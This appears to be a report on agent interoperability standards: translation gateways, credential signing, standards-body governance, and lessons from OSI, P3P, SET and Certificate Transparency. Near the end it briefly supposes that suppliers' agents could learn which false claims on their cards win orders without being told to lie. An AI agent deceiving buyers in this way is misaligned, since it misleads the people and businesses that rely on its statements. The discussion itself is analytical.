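In the middle range, the gateway helps preserve a split that lowers the firms' combined score. At q = 1/2, each B-firm gets 10 points, one more than if everyone used A, while each A-firm gets 11, two fewer than if everyone used A. The total is 106 instead of 114. The gateway also weakens the chain reaction that could have ended the split. After one B-firm moves to A, a second gains by following only if q is below 1/5, because the gateway already lets it reach the firms on A.

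Firms can leave a common standard even after all of them have adopted it. If everyone is on A, a B-firm that returns to B alone gets 4 + 9q instead of 9, so it gains by leaving when q exceeds 5/9. A perfect gateway would raise the total by 16 points to 130, so even a perfect one isn't worth building if it costs the firms more than that.

*Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (Farrell and Saloner, 1992) concludes that markets without converters are often inefficient, but that adding converters can make matters worse. *Modeling the dynamics of network technology adoption and the role of converters* (Sen, Jin and colleagues, 2009) models users who continually reconsider their choice of technology. In this model, better converters sometimes reduced the number of users of one technology, or of both. They could also keep users switching back and forth indefinitely, whereas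 without converters the market always settled. The model's users look only at current adoption, so companies that plan ahead might avoid some of these problems.

One of their examples is a video service with a cheap standard version and an expensive high-definition one. If the cheap equipment can also display high-definition calls, many customers will buy it and enjoy the better picture sent by others. But if everybody buys it, nobody sends high-definition video. Agents could face a similar problem if a gateway let companies on a basic standard read verified records from a stricter one without supplying any of their own.

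Sponsors can also influence q. Farrell and Saloner found that a technology's only supplier may have an incentive to make conversion costly. Farrell and Simcoe add that a company can offer a one-way converter, which gives its own users access to a rival's network but keeps the rival's users out. However, *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards*, which models digital goods, found that rivals would agree to supply cheap converters unless network effects were very large. Compatibility softened price competition, so both rivals earned more. A company's support for gateways is therefore not proof that customers will benefit.

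### Can agents write the translators?

Connecting ten protocols directly takes 45 two-way translators, one for each pair. Connecting them through a common format takes only ten, one for each protocol. When a protocol changes, as MCP did in July 2026, somebody has to update nine translators if the connections are direct, but only one if they go through the common format.

*Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) proposes a gateway of the second kind. The gateway reads a message, converts it into a common, protocol-independent format, rebuilds it in the target protocol and checks the result. Every message is therefore translated twice, and the losses compound. If each translation preserves 80% of the value and the losses are independent, 64% gets through. In the ten-firm example, a direct translator with q = 0.8 would make the split worthwhile, but going through the common format would not,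 because 0.64 is just below the 2/3 threshold. The common format is also a standard itself, and someone has to get ten groups of developers to accept it.

Agents that write code could make this choice less important. Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that agents can translate between data formats and use interfaces designed for people, which makes interoperability "dramatically cheaper and effectively unavoidable". A dominant platform could then no longer keep its users by refusing to publish an interface. Marro and Torr also expect security risks, technical debt and legal friction.

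Checking translators can cost far more than writing them. A new protocol and its code cost $0.043 in Marro's Agora experiment, and at that rate 45 translators would cost less than $2. But if a technician paid £30 an hour spends an hour checking each one, checking all 45 would cost £1,350, while checking the ten needed with a common format would cost £300. The common format therefore saves money when mistakes are expensive enough to justify a human check. Farrell and Simcoe warn that in ordinary computers, device drivers, which translate between an operating system and hardware such as printers, are widely believed to be the most common cause of system failures.

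Some mistakes are hard to find because the translated message looks correct. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of a well-formed request to book a flight to "New York". The protocol can confirm that the destination is text, but not that both agents mean the same place by it. *Beyond Message Passing* finds a similar gap in MCP, which has no mechanism for agents to clarify what they mean or check each other's intentions. A language model may infer the meaning from context better than older software could, but relying on that inference is risky when the message involves a payment.

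The target protocol may also have no way to express part of a message. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes IBM's Agent Communication Protocol as having separate message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering an offer. A gateway to a protocol without those types would have to put a counter-offer into ordinary text, which the other agent might read as an acceptance. The paper also finds that none of A2A's four official example extensions addresses governance, so a condition such as "delete this enquiry after 30 days" might get lost.

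### One credential crosses a gateway

Trust is harder to translate between standards than messages are, because changing a signed document, even by translating it perfectly, invalidates its signature. If the laboratory uses standard A and the sensor supplier uses standard B, translating the laboratory agent's signed £500 grant for sensors into standard B would invalidate the signature on it.

The gateway checks the laboratory's signature and translates the terms of the grant into B's format. The original signature doesn't match the translated text, and only the laboratory could replace it, so the gateway signs the translation with its own key. The supplier receives a statement that the laboratory has authorised the purchase, but the valid signature on it is the gateway's.

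| With the original grant | With the translated grant |
|---|---|
| The supplier checks the laboratory's signature | The supplier takes the gateway's word that it did so |
| The grant covers sensors only | It covers "laboratory equipment", if B has no narrower category |
| The agent proves to the supplier that it holds the key named in the grant | The agent proves this to the gateway, which vouches for it |
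| The supplier checks whether the laboratory has revoked the grant | The supplier depends on the gateway's last check |
| The supplier can prove in a dispute what the laboratory signed | The supplier can prove only what the gateway signed |
| The laboratory and the supplier see the spending limit | The gateway sees it too |

The wider category is dangerous because the agent could now use the grant to buy a £500 microscope. A careful gateway would refuse to translate any limit it cannot express exactly, although this would block some legitimate purchases. Delays also add up. If the gateway updates its list of revoked grants every 30 minutes and the supplier updates its copy of that list every 30 minutes, a cancelled grant could remain usable for almost an hour.

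The gateway also becomes a valuable target. A thief with the key to the laboratory's agent can spend only £500, while one with the key to a gateway that serves 1,000 such laboratories can forge grants worth £500,000. If suppliers have no other way to check the spending limits, the gateway thief can raise those too.

One remedy is to attach the original grant to the translated message. The supplier can then check the laboratory's signature, but only with software that can read A's credentials. In effect, the two sides share a standard for credentials and use the gateway only for other messages.

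Another option is for the laboratory to sign the grant twice, once in each format. Farrell and Simcoe use the term multi-homing for joining several incompatible systems instead of converting between them. This suits credentials well because an extra signature takes almost no effort and both signatures remain valid. But the bank would again have to keep a running total across both versions, or the agent could spend £500 under each.

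Attestation of the gateway's translation program would reveal a change to the program, but not a badly chosen category.

These losses affect the choice between a gateway and a common standard. If half the value of a new trading partner comes from being able to verify its authority, a gateway that carries only messages has a q of at most 1/2. With such a gateway, the B-firms would keep their own standard and the group as a whole would not benefit.

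### Choosing a lenient standards body

A sponsor that wants users to trust its standard can ask an outside body to approve it. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, studied how sponsors choose among such bodies. As Farrell and Simcoe summarise the result, a sponsor picks the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users to adopt the standard.

For example, suppose a standard costs £1,000 to adopt and is worth £1,800 if it is secure and nothing if it isn't. Two bodies approve every secure design, but the strict one also approves 10% of insecure designs and the lenient one approves 50%. If users initially think a design has a 50% chance of being secure, the lenient body's approval raises that chance to 67%. The standard is then worth £1,200 on average, so users adopt it. The sponsor therefore has no reason to go to the strict body, which is more likely to reject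 the design.

If users initially put the chance at 30%, lenient approval raises it only to 46%. The standard is then worth about £830 to them, less than the £1,000 it costs to adopt. The sponsor must either seek approval from the strict body, which would raise the chance to 81%, or make a concession. Waiving a £200 licence fee would be enough, because it would cut the cost of adoption to £800.

*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, found evidence that standards bodies friendlier to sponsors required fewer concessions from them, and that better standards tended to go to the friendlier bodies. Choosing a lenient body is therefore not in itself a sign of a bad standard. Lerner and Tirole add in a working-paper version that a sponsor with few bodies to choose from must concede more to users than it would like.

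All this assumes that users know how strict each body is. If they mistake the lenient body for the strict one, they will adopt the weaker design and lose about £170 each on average. The risk is greater for security than for convenience, because a company can see at once whether two agents exchange messages but may not notice for years that their credentials are easy to forge. The costs may also fall on others, as when a shop saves money by adopting a weak payment standard and its customers lose money to fraud.

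### The case for several standards

The ten firms knew exactly what each standard was worth. In practice, nobody knows this about a new design, and a fault in a common standard affects every firm that uses it. Suppose A may have a security flaw that takes a year of use to discover and then loses every firm on A 4 points a year. If it does, and all ten firms have settled on A and can't leave, they would get 74 points a year instead of the 106 available on B, a loss of 160 points over five years.

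A trial year with both standards in use yields 82 points instead of 114, a loss of 32. If B is sound and everyone moves to the better standard afterwards, the trial is worthwhile when the chance of a flaw in A exceeds 32/160, or 20%. But if the firms could later leave A at a total one-off loss of 50 points, the chance would have to exceed 32/50, or 64%. The danger of choosing too early therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to switch later.

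A gateway with q = 1/2 would reduce the loss in the trial year to 8 points and the required chance to 5%. However, if A proved sound, the B-firms would rather keep the gateway than move to A. Five more years of the split would lose another 40 points and raise the required chance to 24%. A gateway built for a trial should therefore have an agreed end date.

Farrell and Simcoe describe a model in which a government does best to prolong a contest between standards, so that the market doesn't settle on a bad one before users have learned more. They note that standardising early also has an advantage, because companies have not yet committed to rival designs. But companies have little reason to contribute technology before they see a way to make money from it, so early standards rely heavily on universities and public laboratories.

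Rival standards also give users bargaining power. While firms are split between A and B, a firm that switches from A to B drops from 9 points to 4, so the owner of A could charge it a fee of up to 5. Once everyone is on A, a firm that left on its own would lose all 13 points, so the owner could charge much more. This argument is weaker for a standard that anyone may use for free, although whoever controls its future versions still has some power.

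A second standard can also keep some agents working when an attack disables the first. It offers less protection if both standards rely on the same software library, or if every message between them has to pass through one gateway.

A single standard is better when most of the value comes from reaching other users, translating between standards would lose much of that value, and users can replace the standard later without too much difficulty. Several standards are better when users' needs differ widely, translation works well, or the proposed design is untested and would be hard to replace. Farrell and Simcoe use the term "standards swarms" for markets where the demand for variety outweighs the network effect.

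Both conditions can apply to different parts of the same purchase. Laboratories and hotels need different words to describe what they buy, and a bad translation of a product description is usually easy to correct. But they can use the same method to sign, limit and revoke a grant, and these are the steps where translation loses the most. A common method would be safer to adopt early if users could replace a broken signature algorithm without replacing everything built on it.

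## What happened to earlier standards for networked systems

The ten firms chose between two finished standards that both worked as promised. Real companies often have to choose while a standard is unfinished, and some later use it to make false claims. Six cases from the 1970s to the 2010s show what happened to a set of network protocols, two languages for agents, a public directory, a format for privacy policies, a payment protocol and the certificates that secure websites use.

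### OSI and TCP/IP

In the 1970s, computers from different makers could not easily exchange data. Even in the 1980s, General Motors had dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers with a mix of largely incompatible equipment. In 1977, representatives of the British computer industry proposed that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write network standards that anyone could build to, so that smaller companies could compete with IBM and the national telephone monopolies (Russell, 2013, *The Internet That Wasn't*).

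The result, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), divided communication into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top. Separate committees could work on separate layers, and each proposal went through four stages before it became an international standard. A small group of contractors developed the alternative, TCP/IP, for ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA. TCP/IP covered less than OSI but was already running.

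For OSI to succeed, computer makers had to agree on the design, build products and persuade customers to buy them. Any interested party could take part, and dozens of delegates from ten countries came to the first full meeting in 1978. Computer engineers wanted each packet of data to travel independently, while telephone engineers wanted a fixed connection, as in a telephone call. The committees included both options. As a result, OSI became larger and more complex, and two products could both follow it and still differ on something basic.

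Governments backed OSI. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost all governments opposed adopting the internet, which they saw as non-standard American technology. Even the US Department of Commerce ordered in 1988 that all computers bought by federal agencies after August 1990 use OSI.

ARPA's own order, five years earlier, had worked much better. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, so its contractors had to switch to TCP/IP, for which they had working software, or lose their connection. A federal agency, by contrast, could obey a purchasing rule by buying a computer that supported OSI and then running a different protocol on it.

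Price mattered too. ARPA had helped pay for adding TCP/IP to popular operating systems, and companies could implement it for free. But they had to buy OSI's specifications from ISO in individual paper copies. By the mid-1990s TCP/IP was the standard for computer networks and OSI had stalled.

Russell mostly blames OSI's open but slow process. Chiappa (2013), an engineer who remembers the period, accepts most of that history in a mailing-list reply titled *OSI*, but gives more weight to TCP/IP's early lead in users. The two explanations are compatible, because a slow committee gives its rival more time to gain users.

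The early winner then proved hard to replace. By 1992 the internet's protocols had run into limits on addressing and routing. When the internet's leaders suggested borrowing a protocol from OSI, engineers revolted. Russell attributes this to prejudice against OSI, but Crocker, who sat on the internet's steering group at the time, says in *OSI* (2013) that engineers were angry at the leaders for choosing before the community had finished comparing the options. In 1996 the community defined its own replacement, version 6 of the Internet Protocol, which carried about 1% of internet traffic by 2013.

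Companies can use MCP and A2A now without paying for a licence, an advantage TCP/IP also had. A committee designing an ideal replacement would have to catch up with software already in use. But several protocols for agent discovery and checkout are already running, so having working software doesn't settle which of those will win. And no one controls the connections between agents the way ARPA controlled its network.

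### KQML and FIPA

Early research projects on software agents tended to invent their own languages. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a US defence research programme in the late 1980s as a common replacement. In the 1990s the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) drafted another standard, which drew heavily on France Télécom's language Arcol. Labrou, Finin and Peng describe KQML and FIPA's language as the only two with full specifications.

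A KQML message named the sender, the receiver, the content and the type of act, such as telling or asking. Defining "telling" precisely was difficult. Arcol defined it by the agents' beliefs and intentions. For example, an agent could inform another that it was raining only if the first agent believed this and believed that the second didn't yet know.

These rules prevented some ordinary business exchanges. In Arcol, the supplier's agent couldn't end a negotiation by saying, "So the price is £400," because it would know that the laboratory's agent already believed this.

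Lies caused a worse problem. Suppose the supplier's agent says it has 20 sensors in stock when it has none. It has broken the rules if it didn't believe the statement, but the laboratory can't see its beliefs. Reading its code may not help, since most programs have no part labelled "beliefs", and two programs with identical lists of beliefs can still behave differently. A developer could claim that an agent complied, and nobody could disprove it.

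Arcol agents needed beliefs and intentions, and had to be sincere and helpful. Developers therefore had to do a lot of work for a guarantee that nobody could check. Requiring sincerity and helpfulness was reasonable for a program that served its own user, Arcol's original purpose, but not for one that bargained with strangers. KQML demanded less sincerity, but projects interpreted it differently and it split into dialects.

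By the end of 1998, agents from different vendors, and even from different research projects, still couldn't communicate with one another. Both languages also lacked basic acts for making a promise or giving permission, which buyers and sellers need all the time. Labrou and colleagues complained that the argument over meaning had drawn attention away from other practical problems. Neither language is among the main agent standards of late 2026.

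Critics in the 1990s proposed a better approach, defining messages by the public commitments they create. A seller that quotes £400 might have to honour the quote for 24 hours and offer every customer the same price during that time. Anyone with the transcripts can check whether it did. The approach applies directly to language models, whose beliefs are no easier to inspect than those of earlier agents. A standard can usefully require the supplier's agent to return the £400 if no sensors arrive by Friday, but not to be sincere about its stock. The dialects are less of an obstacle now, since a language model can often work out an unfamiliar phrase.

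### UDDI

Around 2000, companies were starting to offer software functions to one another over the web, and their programs needed a way to find these functions. eWeek's *Web services registry open for business* compared the proposed solution, Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI), to the yellow pages. A company could register its services for free with IBM or Microsoft. SAP later ran part of the registry too, and the operators copied entries between their sites to keep their lists identical.

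The UDDI Business Registry's software worked. The operators' closing statement, OASIS's *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, reports five years of operation and more than 50,000 entries. But the registry also needed companies to keep their entries up to date and someone to remove bad ones. Microsoft's *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005) says that anyone could publish, nobody checked quality and the registry had no direct funding. The registry filled up with poor data, and the operators closed it on 12 January 2006.

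Checking the entries would not have been very expensive. If each took five minutes a year, 50,000 entries would need about 4,200 hours a year, or £125,000 at the technician's rate of £30 an hour. IBM, Microsoft and SAP could easily have afforded that, but each would have paid for a list that its competitors could use equally well, which may explain why none of them paid for the checks.

The UDDI registry's operators said that its main purpose was to prove that the specifications worked, and that it had far exceeded this goal. Tilkov (2005), in *UDDI Public Cloud Discontinued*, agreed with another blogger that this was "revisionist history". The launch report supports him, since it announced that the registry was open for business and quoted one of UDDI's designers calling the project essential to the future of computing.

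UDDI itself survived longer inside companies. *Milestones* (2006), a timeline from the UDDI community, presents the public registry's closure as the end of a move towards internal registries, and Microsoft and IBM continued to include UDDI in their products. An employer can make someone responsible for every entry in a private registry, an advantage the public one lacked.

Public directories of agents have the same problem with stale and false entries. Some of the upkeep is now easier to automate, since a directory could contact every listed agent each night and drop those that don't reply. This would remove dead entries but not false ones. Suppliers have more reason to keep agent cards on their own websites up to date, because an outdated card loses them sales and they can correct it themselves, but the laboratory still has to find the website.

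### P3P

Few people read the privacy policies of the websites they visit. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the W3C published in 2002, let browsers read them instead. A website described its practices in a detailed, machine-readable file. It could also send a compact policy, which used short codes to describe its cookies (small files that websites use to recognise a browser). For example, TEL stood for telemarketing, and NOR meant that the site kept no information after the visit.

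Internet Explorer used the compact policies to decide which cookies to accept. By default, it blocked cookies from third parties such as advertisers if they had no compact policy, or if the policy's codes listed certain uses of personal data. The scheme therefore relied on websites to tell the truth even when that would get their cookies blocked, and on regulators to punish those that lied.

Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected P3P compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, or 34%. Their software looked for invalid codes, missing codes and contradictions, such as a promise to collect no identifying data next to a code for telemarketing. Cranor had herself helped to steer the P3P specification, according to IAPP's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010).

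Some of the errors were typing mistakes, but others were hard to explain that way. In 2009, Facebook's entire compact policy was the invented code HONK, and Amazon's was AMZN. Internet Explorer ignored codes it didn't recognise and never checked whether the required ones were there, so 98% of the faulty policies got past its default filter.

Policies without formal errors could be just as false. One blog recommended a string of codes that would get cookies past any privacy setting, and 4,360 of the websites used that string. Leon and colleagues examined 30 of these sites. Half had no human-readable privacy policy, and none of the policies on the other half properly matched the codes. Microsoft's support site recommended an invalid string as a fix for a different problem, and that string appeared 2,756 times.

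The 34% covers only the sites studied, not the whole web, because the researchers started from lists of popular sites, certified sites and sites already known to use P3P. A few hosting companies account for many of the errors, and the share fell to 24% when the researchers counted each domain only once for each distinct policy. Both figures are minimums, because the software couldn't detect false policies that were correctly formatted.

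Certification made no visible difference to the error rate. Of the 391 sites in the study with both a compact policy and a TRUSTe privacy seal, 34% had errors in the policy, the same share as in the full sample.

Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had taken no action against anyone for a deceptive machine-readable policy. Suppose an honest policy would cost an advertiser £1,000 a year in blocked cookies. Lying without a penalty would save the advertiser that £1,000. If the penalty were £5,000, honesty would be cheaper only if the advertiser's chance of paying it each year exceeded 20%.

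The same could happen to agent cards. If the laboratory's agent refuses every supplier whose card lacks the line "we delete enquiries after 30 days", suppliers will add the line whether or not they delete anything. Other claims are easier to test. If a supplier promises to answer requests for quotes within two seconds, the laboratory's agent can measure the delay and stop using a slow supplier. A buyer's agent should therefore give little weight to any claim that nobody can test and that nobody will punish a supplier for breaking.

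### SET and SSL

In the mid-1990s, online shoppers had to send their card number to shops they might never have heard of. Visa and Microsoft began one project to make this safe, while MasterCard, IBM and others began another. The two groups then joined to create Secure Electronic Transaction (SET), according to American Banker's *Electronic Commerce*.

SET hid the card number from the shop and the list of purchases from the bank, as Shoniregun and Zhao, in *SET*, explain. It did this with a dual signature. The customer's software hashed the order and the payment details separately, joined the two hashes, hashed the result and signed it:

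signature = Sign(H(H(order) ‖ H(payment))),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The shop received the order and the hash of the payment details. The bank received the payment details and the hash of the order. Each could recompute the signed value and confirm that the two halves belonged together, without reading the other half.

Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), the forerunner of the encryption that websites use today, did much less. It protected the card number on its way to the shop, but it didn't stop the shop from reading the number or prove that the customer owned the card.

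SET's guarantees depended on many people adopting it at once. Customers and shops both had to install special software, as TechTarget's *Secure Electronic Transaction* notes, and banks had to connect to the system. If 10% of customers and 10% of shops had installed the software independently, only 1% of purchases could have used SET. With SSL, a customer needed only an ordinary browser.

By the time SET products were ready, SSL was already widely used and, according to Datamation's *On your mark, get SET, wait!*, working fine. Retailers were among SET's critics, although one supporter told American Banker that some merchants were losing 10% to 50% of their online sales. Under SSL, the merchant was liable for fraud. Agnew writes that some merchants with large profit margins accepted this risk, but many others found it too high. Shops and customers stayed with SSL, and few adopted SET.

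A later system shows that people will put up with extra steps if the right party benefits. 3-D Secure, better known as Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode, asked customers for a password during an online purchase. Murdoch and Anderson found serious faults in it in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode*. The password form had no address bar, so customers couldn't easily tell who was asking, and many banks let people register a password during a purchase after weak identity checks. 3-D Secure also gave customers less privacy than SET, because the bank saw a description of what they were buying.

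Even so, Verified by Visa alone had 250 million users by 2010. Merchants that used 3-D Secure had less liability for disputed payments, and *Can We Fix the Security Economics of Federated Authentication?* says they also paid lower card fees. Banks could in turn pass liability to their customers through the terms and conditions.

Google's AP2, like SET, uses signatures to record what the buyer approved. An agent can install software and manage keys without involving its principal, which removes one of SET's main obstacles. Suppliers will still want some benefit, and a rule that frees them from liability once they have checked a signed mandate would give them a strong reason to check it. But if the laboratory then has to pay for every mistake or theft, it could end up worse off than if it had no mandate.

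### Web certificates and DigiNotar

A browser that opens an encrypted connection to Gmail must check that the key at the other end belongs to Google. A certificate authority, a company that browsers trust, signs a certificate confirming this. There are hundreds of these companies, and in 2011 almost any of them could issue a certificate for any website. Google could choose a careful authority and still be at risk from a careless one it had never used.

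In the summer of 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a careless Dutch certificate authority, to issue at least 531 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar knew of the breach by 19 July at the latest, according to Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*, but it told nobody. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), the company acknowledged the attack only after someone in Iran tried to log in to Gmail, saw a certificate warning and posted about it on a forum.

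According to SANS's summary of an interim report by Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, computers at 300,000 internet addresses had checked the false Google certificate with DigiNotar between 4 and 29 August, and more than 99% of the addresses were in Iran. The attacker could have read those users' email. Parts of DigiNotar's logs had disappeared, so the company couldn't list every certificate that needed revoking. Browser makers had to reject all of DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt on 20 September.

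Certificate Transparency, which Laurie helped to design at Google, makes secret certificates useless. It works in four steps:

1. The authority sends each new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include it.
3. The browser checks these promises when it visits the website and refuses a certificate that has too few.
4. Monitoring services read the logs and tell website owners about new certificates in their names.

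Browsers refuse certificates that are missing from the logs, so an attacker who wants them to accept a false Google certificate has to log it, where Google can see it.

The logs themselves could cheat, so each one stores its certificates in a tree of hashes. With four certificates, the log first computes their hashes, H1 to H4. It then combines these in pairs:

H12 = H(H1 ‖ H2), H34 = H(H3 ‖ H4), root = H(H12 ‖ H34).

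The log signs the root and publishes it. To prove that certificate 3 is in the tree, the log only has to supply H4 and H12. Anyone can hash certificate 3, combine the result with H4 and then with H12, and compare the answer with the root. The proof needs about 20 hashes for a million certificates and 30 for a billion. A similar proof shows that a newer tree contains the whole of an older one, so the log can't delete an entry without detection. If it shows different trees to different people, they can detect this by comparing the signed roots.

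Laurie states in a later draft that the logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but help people notice it. In one case from 2015, wrongly issued certificates were discovered and invalidated within three days, whereas DigiNotar had kept quiet for more than a month.

Few websites would have had a reason to adopt Certificate Transparency voluntarily. A site that logs its own certificates gains little if browsers still accept unlogged ones, because an attacker could use one of those. The protection starts when browsers reject every certificate that isn't in the logs. APNIC's *Certificate Transparency to the rescue* (2017) credits Google with leading the effort, and the project's own site, Certificate Transparency, names Chrome and Safari among the browsers that help to enforce the rule. If a certificate authority ignored the rule, its certificates would have caused error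 messages in those browsers.

Key pinning, a rival remedy, put the burden on website owners, who had to tell browsers which authorities could issue their sites' certificates. *Certificate Transparency: a bird's-eye view* describes it as far too easy to misuse and says it never became widely used.

Issuers of agent credentials could use the same kind of log. A company registry that vouched for sensor suppliers could log every credential it signed, and a supplier would soon see if someone had obtained one in its name. Publicly logging the laboratory's grant to its agent would reveal the grant's £500 limit, but a log could instead hold hashes of such grants, each made with a secret random value. Agents have no equivalent of the browser, through which a few companies control access to most websites. Payment networks or large agent platforms might come closest.

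### The six cases compared

| Case | Working code first? | Who bore the cost? | Could others check the claims? | Who could enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSI | No, committees designed it first | Computer makers and their customers | Yes, by connecting two products | Governments, as buyers |
| TCP/IP | Yes | Largely the US government | Yes, in the same way | ARPA, on its own network |
| KQML and FIPA | Yes, but only within separate projects | Developers | No | Nobody |
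| UDDI | Yes | IBM, Microsoft and SAP | Yes, but nobody did | The operators |
| P3P | In one major browser | Websites that told the truth | The format, but rarely the content | Browser makers and regulators |
| SET | No, products came late | Customers, shops and banks | Yes, through signatures | Card networks |
| SSL | Yes | Shops, which were liable for fraud | Only that the connection was secure | Nobody needed to |
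| Certificate Transparency | Certificates were already in use | Certificate authorities and log operators | Yes, by anyone | Browser makers |

Working code helped TCP/IP and SSL, but UDDI had five years of it and still closed. A powerful enforcer wasn't enough either. Microsoft used its power over websites through Internet Explorer to make them send a string of codes, and they did, but anyone could copy the codes the browser checked for from a blog. Google used its position in much the same way to get certificates into public logs, but its browser checked for a promise from a log, which is hard to fake.

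### Does open win, and does simple win?

OSI and TCP/IP were open in different ways. Any interested party could help design OSI, while a small group of ARPA contractors designed TCP/IP, which anyone could use for free. Saying that the internet succeeded because open standards win, as people often do, obscures this difference. The cases suggest that free use helps a standard spread and that unlimited participation can slow it down.

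Anyone could publish entries in UDDI, and the quality of its data suffered. Certificate Transparency, by contrast, depends on letting anyone inspect its logs. The effects of openness therefore depend heavily on whether a standard is open to designers, users, publishers or inspectors. An agent registry could reasonably be free to use and open to inspection while charging for entries or checking them.

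The claim that simple standards win fits SSL and TCP/IP well enough, but not P3P. P3P's compact policies, a simple version of a more detailed format, spread but were mostly useless. Only 21% of the sites that sent one also had the full policy that the rules required. Certificate Transparency made web certificates more complicated but spread anyway, because browser makers insisted on it and most website owners never had to learn how it worked. 3-D Secure also reached hundreds of millions of people, despite adding a step to every purchase.

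Simplicity seems to matter most when adoption is voluntary and the people who have to do the work get little in return. This was true of both customers and shops under SET. Designers of agent protocols can reduce the work, assign it to a party that benefits, or have software do it.

### How much six cases can prove

The table has four columns of possible causes. Even if each had only two values, they could combine in 16 ways, and eight rows can cover at most half of those. These cases alone therefore aren't enough to tell whether, say, a standard with checkable claims but no enforcer would usually succeed. The cases also aren't independent, since Microsoft and IBM each appear in three of them.

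Hindsight also affects which cases people remember and how they describe them. Many free, simple protocols with working code must have disappeared without anyone writing their history, and including them would make those qualities seem to matter less. Winners' accounts also need caution. Russell argues that the internet's designers and sympathetic historians wrote most of its history, while almost everyone forgot OSI. Success also depends partly on how people define it, since the UDDI operators called the registry they had shut down a success and companies kept using the software.

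The biggest difference between earlier standards and those for agents may be how quickly they rise and fall. OSI took nearly 20 years to go from proposal to failure, and UDDI's registry lasted five years. IBM gave up its agent protocol after five months. If agents can write their own translators between protocols, an early lead in users may matter less than it did for TCP/IP, and a mistake may be easier to undo. People still set the pace of contracts, liability rules and purchasing decisions, so the lessons from SET and 3-D Secure are less likely to go out of date.

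Faster adoption doesn't make false claims less profitable. Thousands of websites took years to copy the same misleading codes from a blog, whereas suppliers' agents could discover in an afternoon which words on a card win the most orders, even if nobody told them to lie.

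## Who sets the rules for shared agent infrastructure

If a supplier's agent finds that it can win orders with a false promise on its card, somebody has to check the promise, and somebody needs the power to exclude the agent. Different bodies now make these decisions and several others that shared infrastructure depends on.

| Decision | Who makes it now | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who may change a specification? | Each project's maintainers, usually under a foundation or standards body | A sponsor steers changes towards its own products |
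| Whose credentials count? | Each platform, payment network or company, for itself | A careless issuer gets in, or a platform shuts out a rival's careful one |
| Who runs the registries? | The sponsors of each directory | Stale entries, biased rankings, removal without appeal |
| Who certifies conformance? | Mostly developers themselves, sometimes with a shared test suite | False claims, or tests that favour one company's software |
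| Who may be refused access? | Each website's owner, within limits that courts are still setting | Exclusion of rivals in the name of security |
| Who pays for upkeep? | Member companies, sponsors and a few public funders | Neglect once the sponsors lose interest |

### Inside the Agentic AI Foundation

MCP and A2A both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, so its structure matters to anyone who relies on them. The Linux Foundation announced it on 9 December 2025, with founding contributions of MCP from Anthropic, the agent software goose from Block, and the AGENTS.md format from OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). OpenAI describes the foundation as a directed fund, which means it has its own budget and purpose but sits inside the Linux Foundation.

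Companies join at one of three paid tiers, and the Agentic AI Foundation charges the following dues.

| Tier | Already in the Linux Foundation | New to it |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (at most eight) | $350,000 | $370,000 |
| Gold | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Silver, 5,000 or more employees | $75,000 | $95,000 |
| Silver, under 100 employees | $5,000 | $10,000 |

Each Platinum member of the Agentic AI Foundation gets a guaranteed seat on the governing board, full voting rights on important policy decisions, and influence over the budget and the approval of new projects. Associate members have no votes or board representation. The foundation lists the Platinum tier as unavailable, so companies beyond the existing eight can't currently buy a guaranteed seat.

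Gold members probably bring in more money than Platinum members. At least 22 Gold members had joined by May 2026, 18 of them by February. At $200,000 each, they would pay $4.4m, compared with $2.8m from the eight Platinum members. The guaranteed seats therefore reflect who joined first as well as who pays.

The Agentic AI Foundation had a board before it had a technical structure. The board appointed a Technical Committee, and in an early account of its work the foundation said members were still discussing which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the board. Each project was also to get its own formal rules for making changes. OpenAI says no single company controls the direction of AGENTS.md.

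Even if that holds for every project's text, the board can influence which standards succeed. It could pay for one project's test suite and not another's, or decline to admit a competing protocol. In February the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) named David Nalley as the board's chair. *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair* (Salivio, 2026) reports that he is an executive at Amazon's cloud business. Amazon has meanwhile gone to court to keep another company's agent out of its online store. A cloud business gains from selling computing to many agents, while a store may prefer customers to browse for themselves, so one company can sincerely want open protocols and still want to keep agents out of its store.

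### Dues, rough consensus and national votes

The IETF has no members, and its mailing lists are free to join. Anyone can submit a draft, and participants speak as individuals, not for their employers. Working group chairs look for "rough consensus", which depends on whether the group has dealt with the serious objections, not on a vote count. People who think the chairs got it wrong can appeal.

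A large company can't win an argument at the IETF by sending 50 employees, but it can pay two of them to follow the argument for three years, which a small supplier can't afford. Employees of Cloudflare and Google wrote the Web Bot Auth draft, for example.

National standards bodies vote on drafts at ISO. A draft normally needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative, so eight countries can block it if 30 vote. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, companies can pay to take part in technical work, but governments have the final say on standards with regulatory consequences. Voting by country gives small states some power, and governments may find it easier to write the standard into law. A laboratory that objects to a standard has to persuade its national body.

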